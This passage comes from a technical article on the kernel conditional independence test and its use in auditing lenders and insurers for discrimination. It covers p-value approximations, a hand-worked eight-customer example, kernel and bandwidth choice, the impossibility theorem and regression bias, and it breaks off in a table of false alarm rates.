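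The product of the separate variances is 1. A test that used this product as the weight would reject whenever T exceeded 3.84, but the correct threshold at the 5 percent level is 11.5, so the false alarm rate would be about 26 percent. The residuals are uncorrelated but large on the same records, and the weights have to account for this.

The weights must also match the statistic. Ritov and colleagues use a one-sided norm but take its null distribution from Zhang and colleagues, who derived it for the two-sided statistic. When the conditional means are known, a one-sided statistic also converges to a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, but the weights differ because the side that keeps its dependence on Z varies more.

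### Four ways to approximate it

The true λₖ depend on the unknown distribution of the data, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them by the eigenvalues of W divided by n. At most n of these are nonzero, even when the vectors wₜ have far more than n entries. The auditor draws a set of squared normal variables, adds them up using the estimates as weights, and repeats this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of the simulated sums that exceed T. To save time, Zhang and colleagues drop eigenvalues below 0.00001.

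A quicker way is to fit a gamma distribution, a two-parameter family of right-skewed distributions, to the mean and variance of the weighted sum. Neither requires eigenvalues:

mean = tr(W)/n and variance = 2 tr(W²)/n².

The shape parameter is mean²/variance and the scale parameter is variance/mean. If all the nonzero weights are equal, the fit is exact. If they are very unequal, the gamma distribution can have too thin a tail. Suppose one weight is 1 and a huge number of tiny weights add up to 1. The terms with tiny weights average out to 1, so the sum is 1 + z², with mean 2 and variance 2. The fitted gamma distribution puts the 5 percent threshold at 4.74, which the sum exceeds 5.3 percent of the time. At the 1 percent level the threshold is 6.64, which the sum exceeds almost 1.8 percent of the time.

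Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulations, where the gamma fit gave slightly too many false alarms. In later work, Pogodin and colleagues found that the fit did not give correct p-values in their tests, and they suspect that regression errors distorted the estimated mean and variance. In contrast to Zhang's result, He and colleagues describe the fit as conservative, meaning that it rejects too rarely. Regression errors lengthen the residuals and so inflate tr(W), which could push the threshold too high, but whether the test rejects too often or too rarely evidently depends on the data.

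Fukumizu and colleagues used local permutation, which means shuffling within bins of Z, with their 2008 measure. This method avoids the chi-squared theory but brings back the problem of choosing the bins.

The fourth method, the wild bootstrap, attaches a random sign qᵢ = ±1 to each record and computes

T_q = (1/n) Σᵢⱼ qᵢ qⱼ Wᵢⱼ

for many random choices of signs. If the null hypothesis is true, the vectors wᵢ already average to zero, and flipping some of them changes little about the length of their sum. If it is false, they tend to point in a common direction. The random signs make them cancel, and the observed T stands out against the flipped versions. The wild bootstrap needs no eigenvalues and no bins.

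Simulation from eigenvalues is closely related to this method. If the auditor multiplies the records by independent standard normal numbers instead of signs, the result has exactly the same distribution as the simulated weighted sum, which follows from rotating to the eigenvectors of W.

### An example with eight customers

Every step of the test can be done by hand for the lender that approves only group +1 at one branch and only group −1 at the other. Suppose the auditor has eight customers, two for each combination of group A and branch Z, and uses linear kernels on X and A. Suppose also that the auditor knows group and branch are independent, with both values of each equally likely. X and A then both average 0 at each branch, so the residuals are X and A themselves.

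For this calculation it is simpler to use the version of the statistic that He and colleagues analyse, which averages over pairs of different records:

(1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) (xᵢxⱼ)(aᵢaⱼ).

Since X = AZ and A² = 1, the product xᵢaᵢ is zᵢ, so each term is k_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) zᵢzⱼ. If k_Z is the equal-label kernel, a pair of customers contributes 1 if they share a branch and 0 otherwise. Each branch has 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, so the statistic is 24/56 = 3/7.

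With a constant kernel on Z, the 32 pairs from different branches also count, and each contributes −1, so the statistic is (24 − 32)/56 = −1/7. This version of the statistic leaves out the terms that pair a record with itself, so it can be negative even though the squared norm it estimates cannot.

With only eight records, the auditor can go through all 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns. For the equal-label kernel they give the following distribution.

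| Statistic | Sign patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 4 | 1/64 |
| 3/14 | 32 | 8/64 |
| 1/7 | 24 | 6/64 |
| 0 | 64 | 16/64 |
| −1/14 | 96 | 24/64 |
| −1/7 | 36 | 9/64 |

The observed value of 3/7 occurs only when all four signs agree within each branch, which happens in 4 of the 256 patterns. The p-value is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016, so the auditor rejects conditional independence at the 5 percent level. With the constant kernel, the two branches cancel in the same data. The observed value of −1/7 is the smallest that any pattern can produce, so the p-value is 1.

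The p-value of 1/64 includes sign patterns whose statistic equals the observed one. The formula in He and colleagues counts only patterns whose statistic is strictly larger, which would give a p-value of 0 here. Ties hardly matter with large samples and continuous data, but they matter with small samples and yes-or-no decisions.

We can apply the other approximations to the same eight customers. The entries of W, including those with i = j, sum to 32, so T = 32/8 = 4. W consists of two 4 × 4 blocks of ones, each with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 4, so both weights are 4/8 = 1/2. The sum ½z₁² + ½z₂² exceeds 4 with probability e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The gamma fit gives the same answer because the weights are equal. Both are surprisingly close to 1/64, given that they rely on a large-sample theorem and the sample has eight records.

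Local permutation gives a larger p-value, and the auditor cannot reject conditional independence. Each branch has two members of each group, so there are six ways to distribute the group labels among its four customers. Two of the six, the original labels and their exact reversal, give the extreme value, so the p-value across the two branches is (2/6)² = 1/9. The sign flips give a smaller p-value because they use the auditor's knowledge that each customer is equally likely to belong to either group, whereas shuffling keeps the number of people from each group at each branch fixed. In a real audit the conditional means must be estimated from the data, and the smaller p-value is only as reliable as those estimates.

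### A gap in the proof

The derivation of the null distribution assumed known conditional means. Zhang and colleagues stated the result for means estimated by ridge regression with a fixed penalty, but they only sketched the proof. Fourteen years later, He and colleagues pointed out that the sketch appears to rely on a property that holds for the true conditional means but does not clearly hold for the estimated ones. They wrote to Zhang and colleagues, who agreed that "there is a gap" between the sketch and a real proof.

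The central limit argument requires vectors wₜ that are independent and have mean zero under the null hypothesis. Ridge residuals still contain some regression error that depends on Z, and the errors for X and A can be correlated. Each residual also depends on all n records through the matrix R, so the residuals are not independent. The stated large-sample distribution may therefore be wrong for some choices of kernel and penalty, though this does not prove that it is.

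For known means there is even a guarantee at every sample size. If all three kernels are bounded by 1, He and colleagues prove that an auditor who rejects when the average over pairs exceeds

32 √(log(1/α)/(n − 1))

has a false alarm rate of at most α. However, this threshold is very cautious. The largest average that the lender's customers could be expected to show with the equal-label kernel is 1/2, and at the 5 percent level the threshold only falls below 1/2 with more than 12,000 records. Eight were enough for the sign flips.

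Pogodin and colleagues supply a proof for estimated means, with a modified procedure. The auditor splits the data into m training records and n test records, and fits the two regressions on the training records only. The estimated conditional mean at a new point z is a weighted average of training features,

μ̂_A|Z(z) = Σᵢ βᵢ(z) φ(aᵢ), with β(z) = (K_Z + εI)⁻¹ k_Z(z),

where K_Z is now the uncentred kernel matrix of the training records, k_Z(z) lists the kernel values between z and those records, and the weights βᵢ(z) need not add up to 1. The auditor subtracts these predictions from the features of the test records, forms the kernel matrices of the residuals, multiplies them entry by entry with the kernel matrix of Z, and applies the wild bootstrap.

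This procedure also drops the original algorithm's needless regression of φ(Z) on Z. The target of that regression is the identity operator, which ridge regression cannot estimate consistently when the kernel is characteristic and Z is continuous. When Z is normally distributed, the estimate is good where records are dense but badly biased in the tails.

The theorem of Pogodin and colleagues states that the false alarm rate of the modified test tends to the chosen level, and its power to 1, if m grows faster than

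n^((β + p)/(β − 1)).

Here β, between 1 and 2, measures how smoothly the conditional means vary with Z, and p, between 0 and 1, is small when the eigenvalues of the kernel on Z fall off quickly. The exponent is never below 2. With β = 1.5 and p = 0.5 it is 4, so an auditor who doubles the test set needs more than sixteen times as many training records to keep meeting the theorem's condition. Few audits have that much data. Pogodin and colleagues used between one and ten training records per test record in their simulations. The theorem supports the logic of the test but gives little information about the error rate in a sample of a few hundred.

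### Computing cost

Computing the kernel matrices takes about n² kernel evaluations, and storing them takes memory for about n² numbers. Inverting K_Z + εI, multiplying the matrices and finding the eigenvalues of W each take on the order of n³ operations. Once the residual matrices are available, the gamma fit takes only n² more operations, as does each draw of the wild bootstrap. With separate training data, the cubic term depends on m, the number of training records.

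This is no obstacle for the 1,648 Californian zip codes, where a matrix in double precision takes 22 megabytes and an ordinary laptop finishes in seconds. With all 98,441 insurance quotes, a single matrix would take about 78 gigabytes, and the arithmetic would increase roughly 200,000-fold. When Pogodin and colleagues ran their test on the insurance data, they had to fit the two regressions on separate halves of the training records to save memory.

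### The 2011 simulations

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 200 or 400 records and between one and five variables in Z. They generated X and A by passing variables from Z through random mixtures of linear, cubic and S-shaped functions, adding independent noise, and passing the result through another such mixture. Only the first variable in Z influenced X and A in one series, while all of them did in the other. They added the same extra variable to X and A to create conditional dependence. They repeated each setting 1,000 times, at significance levels of 1 and 5 percent.

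When the null distribution was simulated from eigenvalues, false alarm rates were very close to the chosen level at sample sizes of both 200 and 400. The test missed dependence more often with each variable added to Z, but the miss rate fell quickly towards zero when the sample grew from 200 to 400.

The KCI test's main competitor was the older kernel measure with local permutation, using 500 resamples. In the series where every variable in Z mattered, the older method clearly gave too many false alarms even when Z had only one variable. With more than three variables, its rate of missed dependence rose rapidly towards 100 percent. It was also slower, especially with many variables in Z, although the KCI test's running time rose more steeply with the number of records. Most of the KCI test's time went into tuning the regressions.

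They then used both tests, along with partial correlation, inside the PC algorithm, which reconstructs a causal graph from a series of conditional independence tests. For each setting, the data came from 100 random graphs on four variables, with samples of 100 to 700 records. The KCI test led to the correct set of equivalent graphs most often.

These results were a real advance at the time and made the test popular. But the simulated functions were fairly smooth, so a few hundred records were enough to learn them well, and Zhang and colleagues tuned the regressions carefully. The reputation for false alarms that He and colleagues describe came later, from problems with harder regressions. The test's generality also makes it less sensitive, even when the regressions are easy. On data with linear relations and normal noise, Zhang and colleagues found similar false alarm rates for the KCI test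 and partial correlation, but partial correlation missed far fewer dependencies.

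## Choosing the kernels

In the example of the lender with two branches, testing the same eight customers gave a p-value of 1/64 with one kernel on the branch and 1 with another. The choice of kernels can also determine the result of larger audits, and a KCI test may need as many as five kernels.

| Kernel | Applied to | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| k_X | the output | which features of the output's distribution the test compares |
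| k_A | the protected attribute | which contrasts between groups the test can detect |
| k_Z | Z, in the statistic | how near two values of Z must be for the test to compare the disparities there |
| k_Z→X | Z, in the regression for X | which patterns the regression can remove from X |
| k_Z→A | Z, in the regression for A | which patterns the regression can remove from A |

Zhang and colleagues use one kernel for both regressions when Z has one or two variables. Pogodin and colleagues choose a kernel for each regression separately by leave-one-out validation. They predict each record from all the others and keep the kernel with the smallest error. They then reuse one of these kernels as k_Z, which assumes that a kernel that predicts well also detects disparities well. This assumption can fail badly, as He and colleagues show.

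### Matching the kernel to the variable

For a yes-or-no prediction, the choice of kernel on X hardly matters, because every kernel that separates the two labels gives the same p-value, apart from small effects of the ridge penalty.

A race variable with several categories needs the equal-label (Dirac) kernel. A Gaussian kernel on groups numbered 1, 2 and 3 would treat groups 1 and 2 as more similar than groups 1 and 3 purely because of the numbering.

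The equal-label kernel can understate large gaps in small groups, because a group's contribution to the statistic depends on its share of the population times its gap from the average. A group with a 2 percent share and a 20-point gap contributes 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 before squaring, less than the 0.006 from a group with a 30 percent share and a 2-point gap. Dividing each group's kernel value by the group's share reverses this order.

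A Gaussian kernel is the usual choice for percentages and scores. A linear kernel on minority share detects only a trend, so it could miss a surcharge that insurers apply in mixed areas but not in areas where the share is very low or very high. Probability scores may need to be converted to log-odds first. On the raw scale, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 treats predicted risks of 0.001 and 0.02 as nearly identical, although the second is twenty times the first.

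If Z contains both continuous and categorical variables, such as accident risk and type of car, the auditor can multiply a Gaussian kernel for the first by an equal-label kernel for the second. The product is zero for different types of car, so each regression learns every type separately, which wastes data if the relationships are similar across types. Replacing the zero in the equal-label kernel with a value such as 0.5 lets the regressions use data from one type to learn about another.

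There is little evidence on how well kernel tests work with data of mixed types. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that users may have to trade off flexibility against ease of use with such data. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) notes that suitable kernels can handle mixed data, but its simulations use only continuous variables.

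### Bandwidth rules

The most common rule sets the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel to the median distance between pairs of records. A typical pair then has a similarity of e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, and the unit of measurement doesn't affect the similarities. Zhang and colleagues used this rule for tests of plain independence and found that results changed little over a range of bandwidths. *A kernel test for quasi-independence* (2020), which concerns censored data, reports that the median rule is adequate in simple cases.

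The median-distance rule can fail on common audit data. If a lender approves 90 percent of applicants, 82 percent of pairs have the same decision, so the median distance is zero and the Gaussian kernel is undefined. If 80 percent of zip codes have minority shares below 10 percent, 64 percent of pairs lie within that cluster, so the median distance is under 10 points. With a bandwidth that small, areas with shares of 50 and 90 percent have a similarity below 0.0004, and the test has little power to detect a pattern that runs across the heavily minority areas. Replacing the shares with their ranks spreads the areas out evenly.

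For the KCI test, Zhang and colleagues scale all variables to variance 1 and use fixed bandwidths for X and A: 0.8 for up to 200 records, 0.3 for more than 1,200, and 0.5 in between. All three are narrower than the median rule's bandwidth for a normal variable, which is about 0.95. Narrower kernels suit larger samples because each record in a larger sample has more close neighbours. The bandwidth for the 1,648 Californian zip codes would be 0.3.

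The bandwidths and penalties for the regressions on Z need more care. With one or two variables in Z, Zhang and colleagues found that half the bandwidth used for X and A and a penalty of ε = 0.001 worked well. With more variables, they chose the bandwidths and penalties by maximum likelihood. If the values are too large, the regressions underfit and leave part of Z's influence in the residuals, causing false alarms. If they are too small, the regressions overfit and can remove real dependence. With a tiny penalty, the residuals almost vanish, and rounding errors can distort the result.

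The median rule is a poor way to set kernel widths for regressions because it uses only the spread of Z, not how X and A depend on Z. In one simulation by Bergen and colleagues, Z consists of seven independent standard normal variables, and X and A each equal sin(2πZ₁) plus noise. The median distance between two values of Z is about 3.6, but the sine wave completes a full cycle every time Z₁ rises by 1. A regression with a kernel that wide will have difficulty fitting the wave.

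Proper tuning requires choosing seven bandwidths and a penalty, and the computing time for each attempt grows with the cube of the sample size. Many users therefore rely on defaults. The Python package conditional_independence, for example, sets the kernel width automatically unless the user supplies one. It has a separate option for a categorical variable, but this is off by default.

### The Generalised Covariance Measure

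With the simplest possible kernels, the KCI test nearly reduces to the Generalised Covariance Measure (GCM) of Shah and Peters. Take linear kernels on X and A and a constant kernel on Z. Let Pᵢ be the product of the two residuals of record i, let P̄ be the average of these products, and let m be the average of their squares. The KCI statistic is then

T = (1/n)(Σᵢ Pᵢ)² = nP̄².

Its null distribution has a single weight, which the auditor estimates by m. The test therefore compares T/m with a chi-squared variable and rejects at the 5 percent level above 3.84. The GCM divides the average product by its standard error,

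G = √n P̄ / √(m − P̄²),

and rejects when |G| exceeds 1.96, or equivalently when G² exceeds 3.84. The two are related by

T/m = G²/(1 + G²/n).

With 200 records, G² = 3.84 corresponds to T/m = 3.77, so the GCM and KCI tests almost always agree. The GCM statistic G keeps its sign, so the auditor can see the direction of the disparity, but T loses the sign by squaring. When X or A has several components, the GCM uses the largest entry of the covariance matrix, which makes it more sensitive to one strong relation, while the KCI test sums the squares of all entries, which makes it more sensitive to many weak ones.

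In kernel terms, the weighted GCM of Scheidegger and colleagues replaces the constant kernel on Z with k_Z(z, z′) = w(z)w(z′). One way to choose w is to train a model to predict the sign of the residual product from Z, and to use the predicted sign, +1 or −1, as the weight. If w always matches the sign of the conditional covariance, the weighted average of that covariance equals the average of its absolute value, so disparities of opposite sign no longer cancel.

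Bergen and colleagues compare the three tests on several points.

| | GCM | Weighted GCM | KCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of X and A | linear | linear | all functions in the RKHSs |
| Disparities that cancel across Z | missed | detected with a suitable weight | detected |
| Regression method | any | any | kernel ridge regression |
| Control of false alarms | uniform | uniform | pointwise |

Uniform control means that a single large enough sample size works for every null distribution in a class. It holds only if the regression errors shrink fast enough throughout that class. The simpler tests so offer a stronger guarantee but detect fewer kinds of dependence.

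### A disparity that changes sign

He and colleagues use an example with an exact solution to show how much depends on k_Z. Z is standard normal, and

X = f_X(Z) + τr_X and A = f_A(Z) + τr_A,

where f_X and f_A are fixed functions and τ sets the size of the noise. Each noise term has variance 1 at every value of Z, and their correlation is sin(βZ). In insurance terms, premiums would rise with minority share at some levels of risk and fall with it at others, and a larger β would mean that the direction changes more often. The positive and negative parts cancel on average, so the GCM cannot detect this dependence with any amount of data. For β = 2, a perfect sign weight would raise the average covariance from 0 to about 0.64τ².

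With linear kernels on X and A, a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth ℓ on Z and exact regressions, the population value of the KCI statistic is

S(ℓ) = ½ τ⁴ e^(−β²) √(ℓ²/(ℓ² + 2)) (e^(2β²/(ℓ² + 2)) − 1).

The square root in this formula is the average similarity between the Z values of two records. The other factors give the average product of the two records' conditional covariances, with similar pairs counting more. The table below gives the values for β = 2, in units of τ⁴. The last column gives the standard deviation that the estimate from 200 records would have if X and A were conditionally independent.

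| ℓ² | Average similarity | Average product | Statistic S | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.034 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.071 | 0.0047 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0070 |

A wide kernel gives nearly all pairs full weight, including pairs whose covariances have opposite signs and cancel. At ℓ² = 100, the statistic is about a tenth of its chance variation, so an auditor with 200 records would almost never detect the dependence. As ℓ grows, the kernel approaches a constant and the test approaches the GCM.

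A narrow kernel avoids the cancellation but leaves few pairs to compare, so the statistic shrinks towards zero as ℓ does. Its chance variation also shrinks. At ℓ² = 0.01, the statistic is half as large as at ℓ² = 1, but its chance variation is only a third as large, so the test still works here. The test fails at much smaller bandwidths because the chance variation shrinks more slowly than the statistic as ℓ approaches zero. With ℓ = 0.0001, a sample of 200 records contains on average only about one pair whose Z values lie within a bandwidth of each other.

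The best range for k_Z depends on β, which describes how the disparity changes with Z, not on f_X or f_A. The regression kernels should suit f_X and f_A. If premiums and minority shares both follow nearly straight lines in Z, leave-one-out validation will tend to select wide kernels. An auditor who reuses a regression kernel with ℓ = 10 as k_Z is then in the situation shown in the last row of the table, even though the regressions are excellent. He et al. give an engineering analogy in which slow trends in vibration data predict how each of two machine parts behaves, but the parts affect each other only through rapid resonances.

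### Choosing a kernel for power

He and colleagues propose choosing k_Z to maximize the test's approximate power. When conditional independence fails, the estimated statistic is approximately normal in large samples, with mean S and standard deviation σ/√n for some σ that depends on the kernel. If the test rejects above a threshold t, its power is approximately

Φ(√n S/σ − √n t/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the second term fades as the sample grows while the first increases. In a large sample, the most powerful kernel is therefore roughly the one with the largest ratio S/σ.

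This approximation has limits in small samples. In the example with β = 2, S/σ is 0.24, 0.21 and 0.10 for ℓ² = 0.01, 1 and 100. These ratios correctly rank the widest kernel last, but they make it look about half as good as the middle one. With 200 records, the widest kernel is nearly useless because the threshold is far above the statistic.

The auditor estimates S and σ on a training split, adjusts ℓ by gradient descent until the ratio stops rising, and runs the test with that ℓ on the remaining records. Choosing ℓ on the same records would favour whichever bandwidth looked significant by chance. An auditor who tried 20 unrelated tests at the 5 percent level would get at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. Tests with neighbouring bandwidths are closely related, so the false alarm rate would rise less, but still enough to invalidate the p-value. He and colleagues also prove that,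 for fixed regressions, the bandwidth chosen this way approaches the one with the best ratio as the training split grows.

One experiment used β = 3, f_X = cos, f_A = exp, τ = 0.1 and 200 test records. The GCM raised few false alarms but failed to detect the dependence. The KCI test also missed it often without power-based kernel selection, but rarely missed it with the selected kernel.

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Kernel Selection for Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test*, independently developed a similar rule, based on the ratio of the statistic to its asymptotic variance. They tune the kernels on X, A and Z together. He and colleagues tune only k_Z, because a new kernel on X or A changes what the regressions must predict, so the regressions have to be retrained. Tuning all three could help if, for example, the groups differ only in the fine shape of their score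 distributions. If k_X is too wide, no choice of k_Z would reveal that difference.

Wang and colleagues search a grid of candidate values. Ten candidates for each of three kernels would make 1,000 combinations, though a computer can evaluate them in parallel. According to He and colleagues, Wang's group avoids gradient descent because errors in the conditional means make it unstable. He and colleagues attribute the instability to inaccurate regressions and argue that gradient descent works well once the regressions are accurate.

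The two groups also set the threshold differently: Wang and colleagues use the gamma approximation, while He and colleagues use the wild bootstrap. He and colleagues think this explains why Wang's method raises fewer false alarms but misses substantially more real dependence. They are assessing a competing method, but a higher threshold would produce this pattern.

Other researchers try not to rely on a single kernel. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) combine several kernels to test unconditional independence. They found that maximizing the statistic for each kernel separately can produce nearly identical kernels, so their method also rewards diversity. *Extracting Rare Dependence Patterns via Adaptive Sample Reweighting* (2025) reweights the records to find dependence confined to a small part of the data. If an insurer overcharged minority areas only in the riskiest 5 percent of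 zip codes, an unweighted average would dilute the disparity twentyfold.

### The cost in false alarms

Choosing a kernel on separate data does not invalidate a test of unconditional independence, because a permutation test keeps its level with any kernel. The KCI test does not have this guarantee, because its threshold relies on approximations that assume accurate regressions. A kernel chosen for power can make the test more sensitive to regression errors and so cause false rejections.

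Even when X ⊥ A | Z holds, the product of the two regression errors looks like a disparity that varies with Z. The selection rule treats this product like a real disparity and selects the bandwidth that shows it most clearly. Testing on separate records does not help, because the test applies the same flawed regressions to them, which produce the same pattern.

He and colleagues measured the effect with the same functions f_X and f_A, using 200 test records and 500 repetitions at the 5 percent level. With 200 training records, the false alarm rate rose sharply over the range of bandwidths that the selection rule tended to choose from. With 1,000 training records, the rate was controlled at every bandwidth. The sign-based weights of the weighted GCM carry the same risk, since a model can learn the sign of a product of regression errors as easily as the sign of a real covariance.

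Selection does not always raise the false alarm rate. In a version with three variables in Z, He and colleagues gave each variable its own bandwidth in k_Z. When X, A and any dependence between X and A all depended on the same variable, selection slightly lowered the false alarm rate, probably because the selected kernel ignored the other two variables. When X depended on one variable, A on another and their dependence on the third, selection could raise the rate if the regressions were undertrained.

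He and colleagues recommend a version of the statistic that also centres the residual kernel matrices, which averages out some of the regression error and makes the selection more stable. An auditor can also refit the regressions on half of the training records and repeat the selection. If the chosen bandwidth or the p-value changes a lot, the result may reflect regression error. A bandwidth fixed in advance would then be safer, though the test would lose some power.

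## Why the test rejects too often

No conditional independence test, kernel-based or not, can keep its false alarm rate within 5 percent in every situation and still detect discrimination. Shah and Peters proved this using distributions that an auditor is unlikely to meet. Most false alarms in audits come from error in the two regressions on Z. A better regression or a better bandwidth can lower a kernel test's false alarm rate.

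### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a test on n records has a false alarm rate of at most α under every continuous distribution for which X ⊥ A | Z holds. The theorem of Shah and Peters then states that for every continuous distribution Q for which X ⊥ A | Z fails,

P_Q(the test rejects) ≤ α.

An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. The theorem holds at every sample size, even when all the variables are bounded. A version of it also covers tests that control false alarms uniformly only in the limit of large samples. X and A may be discrete, so an audit of yes-or-no loan decisions across racial groups is no easier in this respect, as long as the conditioning variable is continuous.

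He and colleagues give an example that shows the reason. Let Z be standard normal, let D be the digit in its thirtieth decimal place, and let X = D + N and A = D + M, where N and M are independent standard normal noise. Anyone who knows Z exactly also knows D, and then only the unrelated noises remain, so X ⊥ A | Z holds. But D takes the values 0 to 9 about equally often and so has variance 8.25, which makes the correlation of X and A

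8.25 / (8.25 + 1) ≈ 0.89.

No regression on Z will recover D in a realistic sample, because two values of Z that agree to 29 places can still differ in the thirtieth. A computer that stores Z in double precision keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it does not record the thirtieth at all. To the auditor, the data look the same as data in which X and A depend strongly on each other and Z is irrelevant. A test that rejects conditional independence in that case will also reject it here, where it holds.

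The proof turns any dependent distribution into an example of this kind. In the Chicago zip code where insurers paid out $172 per car and Geico charged $409, for example, we could change the recorded loss to 172.0000000409. If we do the same for every zip code, anyone who knows the new loss exactly can read the premium from its last digits. The minority share then adds no information about the premium, so X ⊥ A | Z holds for the altered data, even though no loss has changed by more than a tiny fraction of a cent. Shah and Peters do this with binary digits and add a little noise so that the result has a density. If a test rejects with probability above α under the original distribution, they can make the change small enough that the test also rejects with probability above α under the altered one.

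A test's rejection rule could in principle be so intricate that even tiny changes affect the result. Shah and Peters address this by considering a very large number of ways to embed the digits and showing that the rule fails for at least one of them.

Shah and Peters construct a dependent distribution that is at least 1/24 away in total variation from every distribution in the bounded null hypothesis. Testing is still difficult because the auditor does not know which digits matter. A mixture of many null distributions, each with its digits in a different place, can come arbitrarily close to the dependent distribution even when no single one does.

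### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply when Z is discrete. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that if Z takes at most countably many values, some test keeps its level at every sample size and makes only finitely many mistakes as the sample grows indefinitely. This technically covers insurance data, since any recorded loss has finitely many digits. But the guarantee only helps once values of Z recur, and hardly any values recur across 1,648 zip codes.

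The theorem also does not apply if the auditor knows the distribution of X given Z, an assumption statisticians call Model-X. The auditor can then draw artificial premiums for each zip code from that distribution and check whether the real premiums are more strongly related to minority share than the artificial ones. Few auditors know an insurer's prices this well. The alternative is to restrict the null hypothesis, usually by assuming smoothness. Chen and colleagues also mention restrictions on shape. For instance, an auditor might assume that premiums never fall as risk rises.

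The t-test for a zero mean has the same defect. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test of a zero mean can both control false alarms uniformly over all distributions with finite variance and have useful power. People use the t-test anyway, because it has pointwise asymptotic level and its power tends to 1 under every fixed alternative. Until 2026 nobody knew whether a test of conditional independence could have both of these properties.

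Sutherland proved that for any test with pointwise asymptotic level α and any ε > 0, there is a conditionally dependent distribution under which the power stays at or below α + ε in the limit. This remains true even if the dependent distributions must have infinitely smooth densities. Sutherland also points out that the proposition with the gap in its proof, from the 2011 paper of Zhang and colleagues, would have implied a test that this result rules out. The proposition therefore cannot hold for all continuous distributions.

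The pointwise result is less severe than the original theorem, because it allows some power against every alternative. Sutherland constructs a test from a measure Δ of conditional dependence that lies between 0 and 1 and that the auditor can estimate consistently. The test rejects at random, with a probability that tends to

α + (1 − α) min(1, Δ/δ),

where δ is a threshold that the auditor sets in advance. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and a true dependence of Δ = 0.02, the limiting power is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, and no amount of data raises it. An auditor who lets δ shrink as the sample grows gains full power against every alternative but loses control of false alarms under some null distribution.

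Regulators who monitor a company continuously can't avoid this problem by waiting for more data. A test that lets the auditor check the evidence after every new record and stop at any time usually has power 1, because it has endless chances to reject. But *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) proves that if such a test of conditional independence controls false alarms uniformly over all null distributions on a bounded range, it has no power against any alternative, however many records the auditor must collect before the first check. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, cite this result as the reason earlier sequential tests assumed a known conditional distribution.

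### If the conditional means were known

Kernel tests also fail on everyday data, where digits in the thirtieth decimal place are not the cause. He et al. found that the difficulty in the KCI test comes entirely from estimating the conditional mean embeddings.

Their argument uses the threshold that guarantees the level at every sample size when the auditor knows both embeddings. With kernels bounded by 1, n = 1,000 and a level of 0.05, it is

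32 √(log 20 / 999) ≈ 1.75.

This threshold is too high to be useful. With such kernels the population value of the statistic is never above 1, however strong the dependence, and the threshold only drops below 1 at about 3,070 records. But with universal kernels the test's power tends to 1 under every fixed alternative as the number of records grows, which the impossibility theorem rules out. The test differs from an ordinary KCI test only in that the auditor knows the conditional means. In the example with the thirtieth digit, such an auditor would subtract D from both variables and find only noise.

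He and colleagues argue that binning Z and shuffling within the bins is still a form of regression, because treating zip codes with similar risk as interchangeable amounts to estimating the conditional distribution at one value of Z from its neighbours. The kernel method may need a weaker assumption than shuffling, whose bounds require the whole conditional distribution to change slowly in a strict sense. For example, two insurers' fixed prices of $400.00 and $400.01 are as far apart as possible in total variation, but their Gaussian mean embeddings almost coincide.

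### The bias under the null hypothesis

Regression errors enter the KCI statistic as a product, as the earlier derivation by Pogodin and colleagues showed. Let b_X(Z) and b_A(Z) again be the errors of the two estimated conditional means. If the regressions come from separate records and X ⊥ A | Z holds, then with linear kernels on X and A the product b_X(Z) b_A(Z) takes the place of the conditional covariance. Putting it into the formula for the population statistic gives

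bias = E[k_Z(Z, Z′) b_X(Z) b_A(Z) b_X(Z′) b_A(Z′)],

where Z′ is an independent copy of Z. With other kernels on X and A, the errors are vectors and inner products replace the ordinary products.

This bias is a squared norm, so it is never negative, and errors at different values of Z rarely cancel. Pogodin and colleagues expect the errors to vary smoothly with Z. If they do, two records with similar Z tend to have errors of the same sign, and k_Z gives such pairs the most weight.

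Ridge regression produces such errors systematically because its penalty flattens peaks. Suppose premiums and minority shares both peak at high risk, and the insurer sets premiums by risk alone. Both regressions underestimate near the peak, so the zip codes there appear to have higher premiums and more minority residents than their risk explains. The auditor would mistake this for a surcharge on minority areas.

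The wild bootstrap does not correct this problem, because its random signs cancel the products of regression errors just as they would cancel dependence caused by real discrimination. In both cases, the observed statistic is large compared with the bootstrap values.

### The threshold shrinks and the bias does not

Suppose the auditor uses linear kernels on X and A and a constant kernel on Z, and does not recentre the residuals. Suppose also that the true residuals are independent with variance 1. The statistic is the average of PᵢPⱼ over all pairs of different records, where Pᵢ is the product of the two residuals of record i. If the regressions were exact, n times this average would be distributed approximately as z² − 1 in large samples, where z is standard normal. Since z² exceeds 3.84 with probability 5 percent, the threshold is 2.84/n.

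With the constant kernel, the bias from regression errors is the square of the average product of the errors, (E[b_X(Z) b_A(Z)])². For example, both regressions might be 0.3 too high at half of all values of Z and 0.3 too low at the other half. The product of errors is then 0.09 everywhere, and the bias is 0.0081. At n = 100 the threshold is 0.0284, well above the bias. The threshold falls to the level of the bias near n = 350, and at larger n the average value of the statistic under the null hypothesis exceeds the threshold. If the product of errors averages 0.01 instead, the bias is 0.0001, and the threshold does not fall to that level until about n = 28,400.

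The false alarm rate starts to rise well before the crossing. The table gives approximate rates at a nominal level of 5 percent, leaving out the small extra noise from the regression errors.

| Records tested | Product of errors 0.09 | Product of errors 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 5% |
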